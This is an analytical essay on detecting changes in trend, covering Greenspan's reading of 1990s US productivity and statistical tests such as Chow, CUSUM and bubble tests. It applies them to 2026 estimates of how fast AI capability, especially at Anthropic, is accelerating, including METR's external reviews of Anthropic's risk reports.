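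Kahn and Rich then tested their model on the data available each August. The probability of high growth rose distinctly in 1998, and by 1999 the estimates looked almost the same as they do with hindsight. They therefore say that the model would have recognised the change within two years, counting from 1997, the year in which it places the shift. Counting from 1995 makes it four years, only a few months ahead of the forecasters' jump in early 2000. They also designed the model after the speed-up, when they already knew it had happened.

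The productivity slowdown of the mid-2000s was a better test of the model. In the third quarter of 2005, slow pay growth raised the model's probability of a low-growth regime. Statisticians then revised pay upwards, the probability fell below 5%, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich, who created the model, dismissed the correct warning as a "false alarm". The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) reports that the same model pointed clearly to a slowdown by August 2007 and now dates its start to around the beginning of 2005. That delay of about two and a half years was still shorter than the forecasters' delay in the 1990s.

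### Greenspan's bet

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, recognised years before most forecasters that productivity growth had risen in the 1990s. He relied heavily on what companies told him, and on an argument from profits and prices. Labour cost per unit of output grows at the growth rate of hourly pay minus the growth rate of productivity. Suppose hourly pay rises by 4% a year, prices rise by 2%, and companies' margins over labour costs are not shrinking. Then labour cost per unit is rising by at most 2%, so productivity must be growing by at least 2%, even if the official figure is lower.

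*FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth (1985-2003)* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2010) traces the debate through transcripts of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. In December 1995 Greenspan told the committee that computers were changing business in ways the productivity statistics missed, mainly because "the data are lousy". He presented this as a hypothesis and said it would probably take five to ten years to know whether it was right.

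By the summer of 1996, Greenspan needed an answer sooner. Unemployment fell to 5.1% that August, a level that many economists expected to push up inflation, and *How the Fed helped the US* (Tran, 1996) reported that he was holding off colleagues who wanted to raise interest rates. He had asked Fed economists to examine the official data industry by industry. *Decomposition of Productivity and Unit Costs* (Slifman and Corrado, 1996), which wrote up their study that November, found that measured productivity in unincorporated service businesses had been falling by about half a per cent a year for two decades, which few people thought plausible.

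The committee left its rate unchanged in September. In November the Federal Reserve staff's briefing, *Current Economic and Financial Conditions* (1996), still reported subdued wage growth and no visible change in the trend of core inflation.

The Fed's staff took much longer to recognise the change, and then they overestimated it. In February 1997 they cut their estimate of trend productivity growth from 1.1% to 0.9%, although they estimated at the same meeting that productivity had just grown at a 2.5% pace. They raised the trend estimate to 1.5% in May 1998, 1.9% in March 1999 and 3% in February 2000. It peaked at 3.5% in August 2000, after revised data had shown productivity growing at a 5 to 6% pace. By December 2001 the staff put trend growth at about 2% for that year and 1.5% for the next. Greenspan became too optimistic as well. In May 2000 he thought productivity was still accelerating,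 but growth for that year, first reported as 4.4%, was only 2.8% in the 2004 data.

### Skill or luck

Later data supported Greenspan's judgement about 1996, and Anderson and Kliesen conclude that he recognised the speed-up before both the Fed's staff and private forecasters. Their second study, *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (2011), points out that he was not relying on anecdotes alone. Research on several hundred large firms, presented at the Fed and elsewhere, had already found very high returns on computers.

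But he had made the same call before December 1995. In December 1992 he suggested that long-run productivity growth might have risen, and in March 1993 he suspected that a recent pickup was "basically real". The boom came three years after these early calls. In the 2004 data, productivity grew by 0.5% in 1993, 1.3% in 1994 and 0.6% in 1995.

The committee had heard similar reports before. In 1984 Frank Morris, the president of the Boston Fed, told it that firms expected extraordinary productivity gains from new equipment, much of it electronic. The staff kept its estimate of trend productivity growth at about 1.25%, and growth averaged 1.4% over the decade. Reports from companies pointed to a technological boom in the mid-1980s, the early 1990s and the mid-1990s, but their timing was right only once.

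The evidence from service businesses was weaker than the usual story suggests. If statisticians had understated productivity growth by the same amount for twenty years, true growth had been higher all along but had not sped up. Anderson and Kliesen note that the study found no support for an acceleration. An article in The American Prospect argues that if the statistics understated productivity growth, they also understated output growth, so the error gave no reason to think the economy had more room to expand.

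That objection is right about the popular version of the story, but Greenspan had a better argument. If productivity had accelerated and pay had not yet caught up, companies' costs would rise more slowly for a while. The Fed's staff found the same effect in simulations in 1998 and warned that it would be temporary. They also thought cheap imports were helping to hold down prices. Greenspan had earlier attributed slow wage growth to workers' fear of losing their jobs, an explanation he dropped in 1999.

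Greenspan seems to have been skilful in working out what was wrong with the data and lucky in his timing. Anderson and Kliesen call the policy a very successful gamble. It was fairly safe, because new inflation figures came out every month and the committee could raise rates at its next meeting if the figures looked bad.

Staff at AI companies report that their tools have made them several times more productive. These reports are similar to those of 1984, though the comparison is only an analogy. They may well reveal an acceleration before any index does, but the 1984 reports sounded just as convincing.

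### Productivity and AI in 2025 and 2026

US productivity growth has picked up again. Truflation's *Labor Productivity Shows Solid Increase Despite Q4 Revisions* reports that output per hour rose by 2.1% in 2025, and GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026) reports a rise of 2.9% over the year to the first quarter of 2026. In September, Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, attributed the US expansion to faster productivity growth but still estimated trend GDP growth at only 2%.

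Quarterly productivity figures are still erratic. *Productivity* (Sethi, 2026) reports a first estimate of 0.8% growth, at an annual rate, for the first quarter of 2026, and a revision from 1.8% to 1.6% for the quarter before. For that earlier quarter, *Q1 2026* (The Productivity Institute, 2026) reports growth of 5.4% in non-financial corporations, the part of the economy whose figures Greenspan trusted most. He would probably have been wary of that number too, since in 1998 he dismissed an official estimate of 6.3% for one quarter as impossible.

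Revisions to older data have changed estimates of trend productivity growth more than any new quarter of data has. Until August 2024, Kahn and Rich's model indicated that productivity was still on its low-growth path, despite strong figures for 2023. Statisticians then revised the national accounts from 2018 onward, which raised measured productivity growth since late 2019 by 0.21 percentage points a year and growth in hourly pay by 0.35 points. The model's probability of a high-growth regime rose to 41%, an increase the Cleveland Fed attributes mainly to the revision.

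A similar model gives a higher probability of a high-growth regime for the end of 2025, but only when it uses output per hour. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) estimates 57% using output per hour and 21% using TFP. The estimates differ because investment in data centres and software gives each worker more capital, which raises output per hour without necessarily raising TFP.

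The San Francisco Fed also ran its model on data ending in 1997. The results were mixed then too, with output per hour more encouraging than TFP, and a boom followed. The bank takes this as a reason for cautious optimism. However, the Cleveland Fed notes that the probabilities from its own model also rose, without becoming conclusive, in the mid-1980s and early 1990s, and no lasting speed-up followed.

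Even if productivity growth has risen for good, the use of AI may not be the reason. Part of the rise may come from building data centres, which, as GSFM points out, takes little labour. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that a few industries account for most of the gains since late 2022. Productivity grew faster in industries that had adopted more AI, but adoption explained little of the overall change. According to Continuum Economics, Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, suggested that firms' greater use of technology since the pandemic might be responsible.

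Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity growth differ widely. The bank BMO cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that generative AI will add about 0.1 points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. Anthropic's researchers estimated in November 2025 that current models could add 1.8 points a year to growth in output per hour, then lowered the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points in early 2026.

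The earlier two-regime calculation gives a rough idea of how soon productivity data could show who is right. With the same noise and the same 10% starting probability, the probability would take about seven years to reach 90% if the effect were 1.8 points, and nearly 19 years if it were 1.1 points. Additional data series that halved the noise would cut these times to under two years and under five years. An effect of 0.1 points would take centuries to detect even with the noise halved.

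## Testing whether the capability trend has changed

Tests for a change in trend should work better on AI capability scores than on productivity figures. New scores arrive every few weeks, and the suspected change is a doubling of the trend's slope, whereas for productivity it is an extra percentage point of growth a year. But before looking at the result, an analyst has to decide which models to include, which curves to compare, whether to treat the date of the change as known, and how many false alarms to accept. A poor choice on any of these can make a steady trend look like an acceleration or hide a real one.

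### Which models to include

Analysts usually keep only the record-setters, the models that scored higher than every earlier release. This leaves out the small, cheap models that companies release alongside their best ones. But a record partly reflects luck. Suppose five equally capable models come out in the same month and each score has a random error of 2 points. The best score will be about 2.3 points above the models' true level on average. With ten such models, it will be about 3.1 points too high. The record rises by almost a point only because companies released more models.

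An analyst can instead follow the main numbered releases from a few companies, but then has to decide which ones count as main. Alternatively, the analyst can convert the records into a daily series, so that a busy month gets no more weight than a quiet one.

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compare the rate of improvement between two of a company's record-setting models with an older baseline rate. They argue that the baseline must come from a fixed period. If it moves forward with the data, continuous acceleration raises the baseline too, and the test may never detect a break, however fast progress becomes.

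They apply the method to Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 about 134 days earlier, so the rate was 43.6 points a year. That is 2.66 times the baseline rate of 16.4 points a year, measured from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ratio is uncertain because it is calculated from only four scores. If each score has a random error of 2 points, the 95% interval for the recent rate runs from about 28 to 59 points a year, or 1.7 to 3.6 times the baseline. This interval doesn't include error in the baseline. Some of the gain may also be Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

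### When the date of the change is unknown

The classic test for a change at a known date is the Chow test. It fits one straight line to all the data, then separate lines before and after the date, and calculates

F = [(S₁ − S₂)/2] / [S₂/(n − 4)]

where S₁ is the sum of squared errors with one line, S₂ is the sum with two lines, and n is the number of models. A large F means that the second line improves the fit by more than chance would explain.

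If the date of the change is unknown, the analyst can calculate F at every possible date and pick the highest. Searching this way makes false alarms more likely, because even a steady trend with random noise will seem to bend somewhere. In a textbook case with one coefficient, keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% requires raising the threshold from about two standard errors to about three.

*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems judge research experiments compared with human experts, used this kind of search. Its main measure, the "compute multiplier", doubled every 14.0 months until a break in December 2025 and every 3.0 months afterwards. The 95% interval for the new doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months allowing for uncertainty about the break date, and 2.3 to 4.8 months with the date fixed at 11 December. Both intervals are well below 14.0 months, so the exact date matters little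 here.

The trend in the same measure also steepens when plotted against the ECI instead of time. The measure doubled with every 15.7 points on the index before GPT-5.2 and has doubled with every 4.6 points since. So this skill began improving faster relative to general capability, and an analyst who tested only the ECI would have underestimated the change.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

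Epoch AI published the most thorough test of this kind in April 2026. It used four measures of capability:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of mathematical ability that combines several benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools.

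For each measure, it prepared four versions of the data: record-setters, main numbered releases, and two daily versions of the record. It fitted eight curves to each. In the table, y is the score and t is years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines, for reasoning models and for the rest | A possible jump and a new constant pace |
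| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a date chosen from the data | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | A pace that rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | A pace that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | A pace that rises at a rate set by p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | A pace that rises by the same percentage each year |
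| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | A pace that becomes infinite at time t₀ |

(Reasoning models work through a problem in a long series of written steps before they answer.) The time horizon is measured in logarithms, so a straight line means that the horizon in hours grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means that its growth rate also rises exponentially.

A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts, using expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024, predicted the scores of later models, and recorded the errors. It then added one more observation, refitted the curve, and repeated this until the data ran out. The main measure, chosen in advance, was the error over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch AI also checked whether removing any single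 observation, or any block of a tenth of the daily data, would change which curve ranked first.

The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence that progress had sped up rather than followed a single straight line since 2023. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. These results held across all four ways of preparing the data.

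WeirdML showed no acceleration: a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained reasoning models for its restricted conditions. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where companies can train models intensively because a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

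The agreement between the three measures is also weaker evidence than it looks. The mathematics index and the ECI share some benchmarks. The time horizon is more independent, but Fithian's results suggest that some of its rapid growth comes from the scale it is measured on.

### A change of pace, but no growth law

Several of the faster-than-linear curves forecast about as well as the reasoning split, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. These results leave open the most important question for takeoff, which is whether progress has shifted to a new steady pace, as the reasoning split describes, or speeds itself up, as the hyperbolic curve describes.

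A simple example shows why the data could not separate them. Suppose an index rises by 14 points a year for two years and then by 28 points a year for two more. The quadratic curve that best fits those four years typically differs from the true path by only one point, which an error of 2 points in each score would easily hide. But the quadratic keeps steepening after the data end, so its forecast is nearly 6 points above a straight line that continues at 28 points a year after six months, and 11 points above it after a year. This is another example of the end-of-sample problem.

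Cross-validation reduces this problem only a little. The period from June 2024 to April 2026 contains only three non-overlapping six-month windows, and the overlapping windows reuse most of the same models. The forecasts also involved some hindsight, because Epoch AI chose its eight curves after reasoning models had become common. Nobody would have known in early 2024 to draw separate lines for those models.

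### How often a test raises a false alarm

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method behind the ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and tested whether it could detect a sudden acceleration. They simulated capability growth that doubled in speed, generated benchmark scores from it, and recalculated the index from those scores alone. They then fitted a bent line to the index and reported an acceleration if the ratio of the slope after the bend to the slope before it exceeded a set threshold.

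With realistic noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months. Detection took about four times as long when noise was four times the normal level as when it was half the normal level. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

This speed came with a false-alarm rate that averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the data. If an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace of progress has doubled, and the test catches every real doubling, an alarm at the average rate raises that chance to only 23%. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend it for flagging cases that deserve a closer look. The simulations also had plenty of data, with about five new models a month in one example, far more than the number that set records.

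When they ran the method on real scores, it placed a bend in April 2024, after which the frontier rose 1.95 times as fast as before. Their threshold for an alarm was 2, so this fell just short. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed a possible speed-up in time horizons when they introduced the measure in March 2025.

The first reasoning models came out several months after this date, which makes it harder to attribute the change to them. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar problem with the time horizon data. It rules out training on human feedback as the cause, since that arrived as early as 2022, and finds that step-by-step reasoning fits better, but not perfectly. Noisy scores can shift the estimated date by months, so a mismatch of that size is weak evidence against an explanation.

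### Watching for a change as the data arrive

The tests so far look back over a complete set of data, but a government or company that monitors AI progress has to decide after every new release whether to raise an alarm. Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection. They developed much of the field for factories, where an inspector wants to stop a faulty machine quickly without stopping a good one too often.

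The best-known method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. For each new reading x, it calculates how much better the reading fits the world after a change than the world before it:

ℓ(x) = ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)]

Here f₀(x) is the probability density of the reading if nothing has changed and f₁(x) is the density if the change has happened. The method keeps a running total that never falls below zero:

W = max(0, previous W + ℓ(x))

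It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold h. Suppose readings average 0 before a change and 1 after it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Then ℓ(x) is x − 0.5. If the readings are 0.2, −0.5, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.6, W goes 0, 0, 0.9, 1.3, 2.4. None of these readings is very unusual alone, but the last three together raise W from 0 to 2.4. The floor at zero keeps a long quiet period from driving W far below zero, which would delay the alarm after a real change.

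*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the choice of threshold with an example in which the average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 readings, too little to see on a chart. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raised the alarm 60 readings after the change, but a threshold of 1 would have caused a false alarm at reading 112.

*Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that the chance of a false alarm has no clear meaning when nobody can put a probability on the date of a change. Statisticians instead use the average time until a false alarm if nothing ever changes. For CUSUM, this is at least e^h readings, according to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019). The average delay after a real change is roughly h/D, where D is the average value of ℓ(x) after the change. Xie and colleagues report a theorem that no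 method can do substantially better when false alarms are very rare.

For a shift in the average of normally distributed readings, D is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. The approximate delays are then:

| Size of the shift | One false alarm per 100 readings | One false alarm per 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 2 readings | 3 readings |
| 1 standard deviation | 9 readings | 14 readings |
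| Half a standard deviation | 37 readings | 55 readings |

Making false alarms ten times rarer lengthens the detection delay by half, while halving the size of the shift quadruples it. Halving the measurement noise has the same effect as doubling the shift, so an analyst who wants earlier warnings usually gains more from cleaner measurements than from a lower threshold.

CUSUM has the shortest delay in the worst case, but *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) shows that other methods with the same false-alarm rate are faster for many possible dates of change. In AI, the choice between methods matters less than the assumptions they share. All of them require a description of normal readings, and most also require a description of readings after the change. Normal readings are harder to describe in AI because the old trend lasted only a few years and covered a few dozen leading models,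 whereas a factory can study a working machine for as long as it likes.

### A test for explosive growth

CUSUM can report that growth is faster than before, but economists also have a test for growth that feeds on itself. They designed it for asset prices. In a speculative bubble, people buy because prices are rising, which makes prices rise faster. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, look for this pattern with the equation

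Δy = α + β × (previous y) + recent changes in y + noise

where Δy is the latest change in the price. If β is zero, the size of the next change does not depend on how high the price already is. If β is above zero, higher prices lead to larger increases, and growth is explosive.

A test on a whole series can miss a bubble that fills only a small part of it, especially if the bubble then collapses. So the method estimates β over every stretch of data longer than a minimum length, divides each estimate by its standard error, and keeps the largest result. Searching so many stretches produces high values by chance, and simulations without a bubble show how high they go. To use the test in real time, an analyst ends every stretch at the latest month and tries every possible starting date.

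Phillips and colleagues applied it to 140 years of monthly data on American share prices relative to dividends. The table shows the main episodes since 1928 and whether two other methods found them: an earlier version of the test, which always starts from the first observation, and a form of CUSUM.

| Episode | Dates flagged | Earlier version of the test | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom before the 1929 crash | November 1928 to September 1929 | Missed | Found |
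| Post-war boom | September 1954 to April 1956 | Missed | Missed |
| Boom before the crash of October 1987 | March 1986 to September 1987 | Missed | Missed |
| Dot-com boom | July 1995 to August 2001 | Found, but only from July 1997 | Found |
| Subprime crisis | October 2008 to April 2009 | Missed | Missed |

The signal for the dot-com boom came more than four years before share prices peaked in 2000. The earlier version of the test, applied to Nasdaq prices, would have detected explosive growth 16 months before Alan Greenspan asked in December 1996 whether "irrational exuberance" had pushed up share prices. Nobody ran the tests at the time, so these results are reconstructions, but past share prices are not revised later as past values of capability indices are.

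The subprime result is less impressive because share prices had already been falling for a year by October 2008, so the test flagged the crash instead of the boom. *Testing for explosive bubbles* (Skrobotov, 2022) notes that the method detects crises as well as bubbles. Some of the test's shorter signals are also likely due to chance. With a 5% false-alarm rate each month, about 80 of the 1,680 months would give a signal even if prices had never been explosive, which is one reason to ignore very brief episodes.

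Economists have since used the method on AI companies. In *From Innovation to Speculation*, Basele, Phillips and Shi found clear signs of a bubble in most of the seven largest American technology stocks, especially in a few such as Nvidia. That is evidence about investors' behaviour and does not show how fast AI is improving.

The test would be harder to apply to capability scores, for three reasons. The first is that the result depends on the scale. A time horizon that doubles every 131 days grows by 38% every two months, so each increase is proportional to the level already reached. Ordinary exponential growth therefore counts as explosive when the horizon is measured in hours. The analyst has to use the logarithm of the horizon, or an index such as the ECI that already behaves like a logarithm.

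The data series is also short. Phillips and colleagues tested stretches of at least 36 monthly observations. With one record-setting model every two months, collecting that many would take six years. In their simulations, the test found bubbles in 98% of series with 400 observations but in only 56% of those with 100. Some ways of allowing for short-term fluctuations also caused many false alarms in small samples. When a statistical rule chose how many recent changes to include, the false-alarm rate was 38% with 100 observations and 56% with 200, instead of the intended 5%.

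The most serious problem is that a lasting change of slope can look like explosive growth. Skrobotov reports research showing that the earlier version of the test gives false alarms when the average growth rate changes once and then stays constant, which is the pattern in Epoch AI's best-fitting curve. Errors that fade very slowly also cause false alarms. A positive result on a capability index would therefore be good evidence that the old trend had ended, but it would not show that AI had started to speed up its own development.

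### How many releases a test needs

An invented example shows how long it takes to detect a change in trend with as much data as AI analysts have. An index has been rising by 14 points a year when its slope doubles to 28, close to the 1.95-fold change that Ho and colleagues found in the real scores. A new record-setting model appears every two months, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points.

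Suppose first that the analyst knows the old trend and the date of the change. The first model after the change is on average 2.33 points above the old line, and the second is 4.67 points above it. The strength of the evidence is z, the estimated change in slope divided by its standard error. Its average value after n releases is

z = (14/6) × √(1² + 2² + … + n²) / 2

The first release gives z = 1.2 and the second gives 2.6. If the analyst raises an alarm when z exceeds 2.5, which would happen by chance alone in about one in 160 tests, two releases (four months) are enough on average.

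But a one-off jump could also produce the two high scores. To rule this out, the analyst has to ignore the size of the gap between the new scores and the old line and look only at how fast it grows. The sum under the square root becomes n(n² − 1)/12, and z reaches 2.6 only after four releases, or eight months.

Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the slope rises 1.3-fold, from 14 to 18.2 points a year, and a jump is possible, z is about 2.3 after eight releases and 2.7 after nine. Detection therefore takes about a year and a half.

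These results are averages, so when the average z is just above the threshold, the test detects the change only slightly more than half the time. To detect it nine times out of ten, the analyst would need three, six and twelve releases respectively.

Two of the assumptions are also too optimistic. Errors in an index probably persist from one model to the next, and the analyst has to estimate the old slope, possibly from only a year of earlier releases. The table shows how each problem alone changes the number of releases needed for an average z of 2.5. For the first problem, it assumes that half of each error carries over to the next score and a new error of 2 points is added.

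| Change in slope | Old trend known, independent errors | Half of each error carries over | Old trend estimated from six releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles, no jump possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Doubles, jump possible | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Rises 1.3-fold, jump possible | 8 or 9 | About 11 | Never |

The last row's entry is "never" because the old slope is too uncertain. Its estimate from six releases has a standard error of 2.9 points a year, and the change in slope is only 4.2 points a year. Even if the analyst waited long enough to measure the new slope perfectly, z would stay below 1.5. With two years of earlier releases, the test would need ten new releases. A longer history helps only if the old trend was steady throughout.

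Not knowing when the trend changed lengthens every delay. If searching for the date raises the threshold from 2.5 to 3.5, the numbers in the first column become three, five and eleven.

Growth that feeds on itself takes longer to detect than a sudden doubling. In the earlier example with β = 0.3, capability would become infinite after 40 months if nothing slowed it down. Even if the analyst knows the old trend, the starting date and the exact shape of the curve, scores with the same error of 2 points give an average z of 0.8 after a year, 2.3 after 18 months and 3.1 after 20. By the time the test is likely to detect the change, half of the 40 months have passed and progress is twice as fast as at the start.

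## How estimates of AI acceleration were made and revised in 2026

During 2026, Anthropic and outside analysts repeatedly estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before. Most of the estimates use the AECI, so comparing them shows how real-time estimates of AI progress change as new data arrive.

### One model above the line

The first estimate came out on 7 April, in the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic calculated AECI scores using about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. It kept only its models that had set a company record and chose one of them as the point where the trend might have bent. It then fitted one line to the scores before the bend and another to the scores after it, and divided the second slope by the first to get the slope ratio. Anthropic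 tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the bend, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

The range is wide because there was very little data after the bend. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis from that spring, gives the slopes for two of the possible bend points. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the bend one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. The slope before the bend is nearly the same in both cases, but in the second case the only model after the bend is Mythos Preview, which came out just two months after Opus 4.6.

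That one score was also imprecise. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic warned that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could have raised or lowered its score. Anthropic also recalculated the index at each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had seemed to bend the trend when it was released. This resembles the real-time test that economists ran on the output gap. Anthropic concluded that its trend had bent upwards, credited the gains to human researchers, and said it did not know whether the faster pace would last.

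Opus 4.7 came out nine days later and was back near the old trend. Anthropic fitted a line with a slope of 13.6 points a year to its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above that line, within the margin of error, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. At that slope, Mythos Preview was five months ahead of the old trend and Opus 4.7 was less than one month ahead. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz took this as confirmation that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was a bigger model.

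Opus 4.7 was weak evidence for or against AI acceleration, because Mythos Preview had had little time to help build it. It also set no record, so it did not enter the slope ratio. Opus 4.8 did not enter the ratio either; Anthropic (2026) judged it no more capable than Mythos Preview in a system card dated 28 May.

### The verdict in spring

Todd concluded that it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun. He thought the most likely explanations were a fluke, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times as large. Anthropic could not keep increasing its models' size that quickly. *Over eight months of progress in two* also judged that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

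Both analyses converted the AECI score into a 50% time horizon. Todd got about 40 hours and the other analysis got 87. This roughly twofold difference shows how little anyone could infer about the pace of progress from one score.

Todd also listed what to watch over the next three months, including whether the next one or two big releases would be above the ECI trend. Opus 4.8 scored only one point more than Opus 4.7, slightly less than the old trend would have added in the six weeks between them. Anyone who applied his test to that release would have found no acceleration. That conclusion was reasonable, but evidence against it later came from models that outsiders could not see.

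### Two risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Anthropic also publishes risk reports on how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. In February it argued that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It criticised a survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

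METR recommended that Anthropic report measures that would give earlier warning, some of which the company already had. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. It also covered unreleased models, including one called Model 2 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 14 August 2026). According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version described a significant speed-up from AI, though less than twofold.

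The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, according to Brinsa. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

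The public wording fits a speed-up of 1.2 as well as one of 1.97, since both are below 2. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress at twice the old pace. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had by 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

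*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites later system cards that gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5, which came out in late September, and about 1.7 for a model in Anthropic's Haiku line.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had been working on its own estimate since the summer. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff had access to Anthropic and did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

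METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could refuse requests for data and redact anything that was not already public. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

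On 5 November, METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, to put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Difficulty affects the estimate because it determines how many index points an improvement in test results is worth. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

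When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested the difference arose because either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Based on all its evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR was unsure how far the gains carried over to work that is harder to specify. AP (2026) made a broader claim than METR, reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

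METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought other factors unrelated to AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

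### A jump, a late start or a flaw in the tests

Much of the gain could still be a one-off jump with Mythos Preview. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted well. If the new slope began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, it was 1.69 times the old one.

The explanations look similar after one year, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the old slope was 15 points a year and the April jump was 5.8 points.

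| Path | Gain, October 2025 to October 2026 | Gain over the following year |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in April, slope unchanged | 20.8 points | 15.0 points |
| Jump in April, then 1.63 times the old slope | 25.5 points | 24.5 points |
| No jump, 1.9 times the old slope from October 2025 | 28.5 points | 28.5 points |

The last two paths differ by only 3 points after a year, and errors in the scores could easily hide that difference. The first path is much lower than both, and the newest models are evidence against it. As Mowshowitz points out, the public models alone could fit a jump with no lasting change of pace, but the unreleased models don't fit that pattern.

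The unreleased models may add less evidence than the same number of independent models would. Two of them, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, each have the same date as a public model and score within 1.7 points of it. dprkay interprets each pair as two versions of the same underlying model. If so, the two unreleased models' scores are closer to repeat measurements than to new observations.

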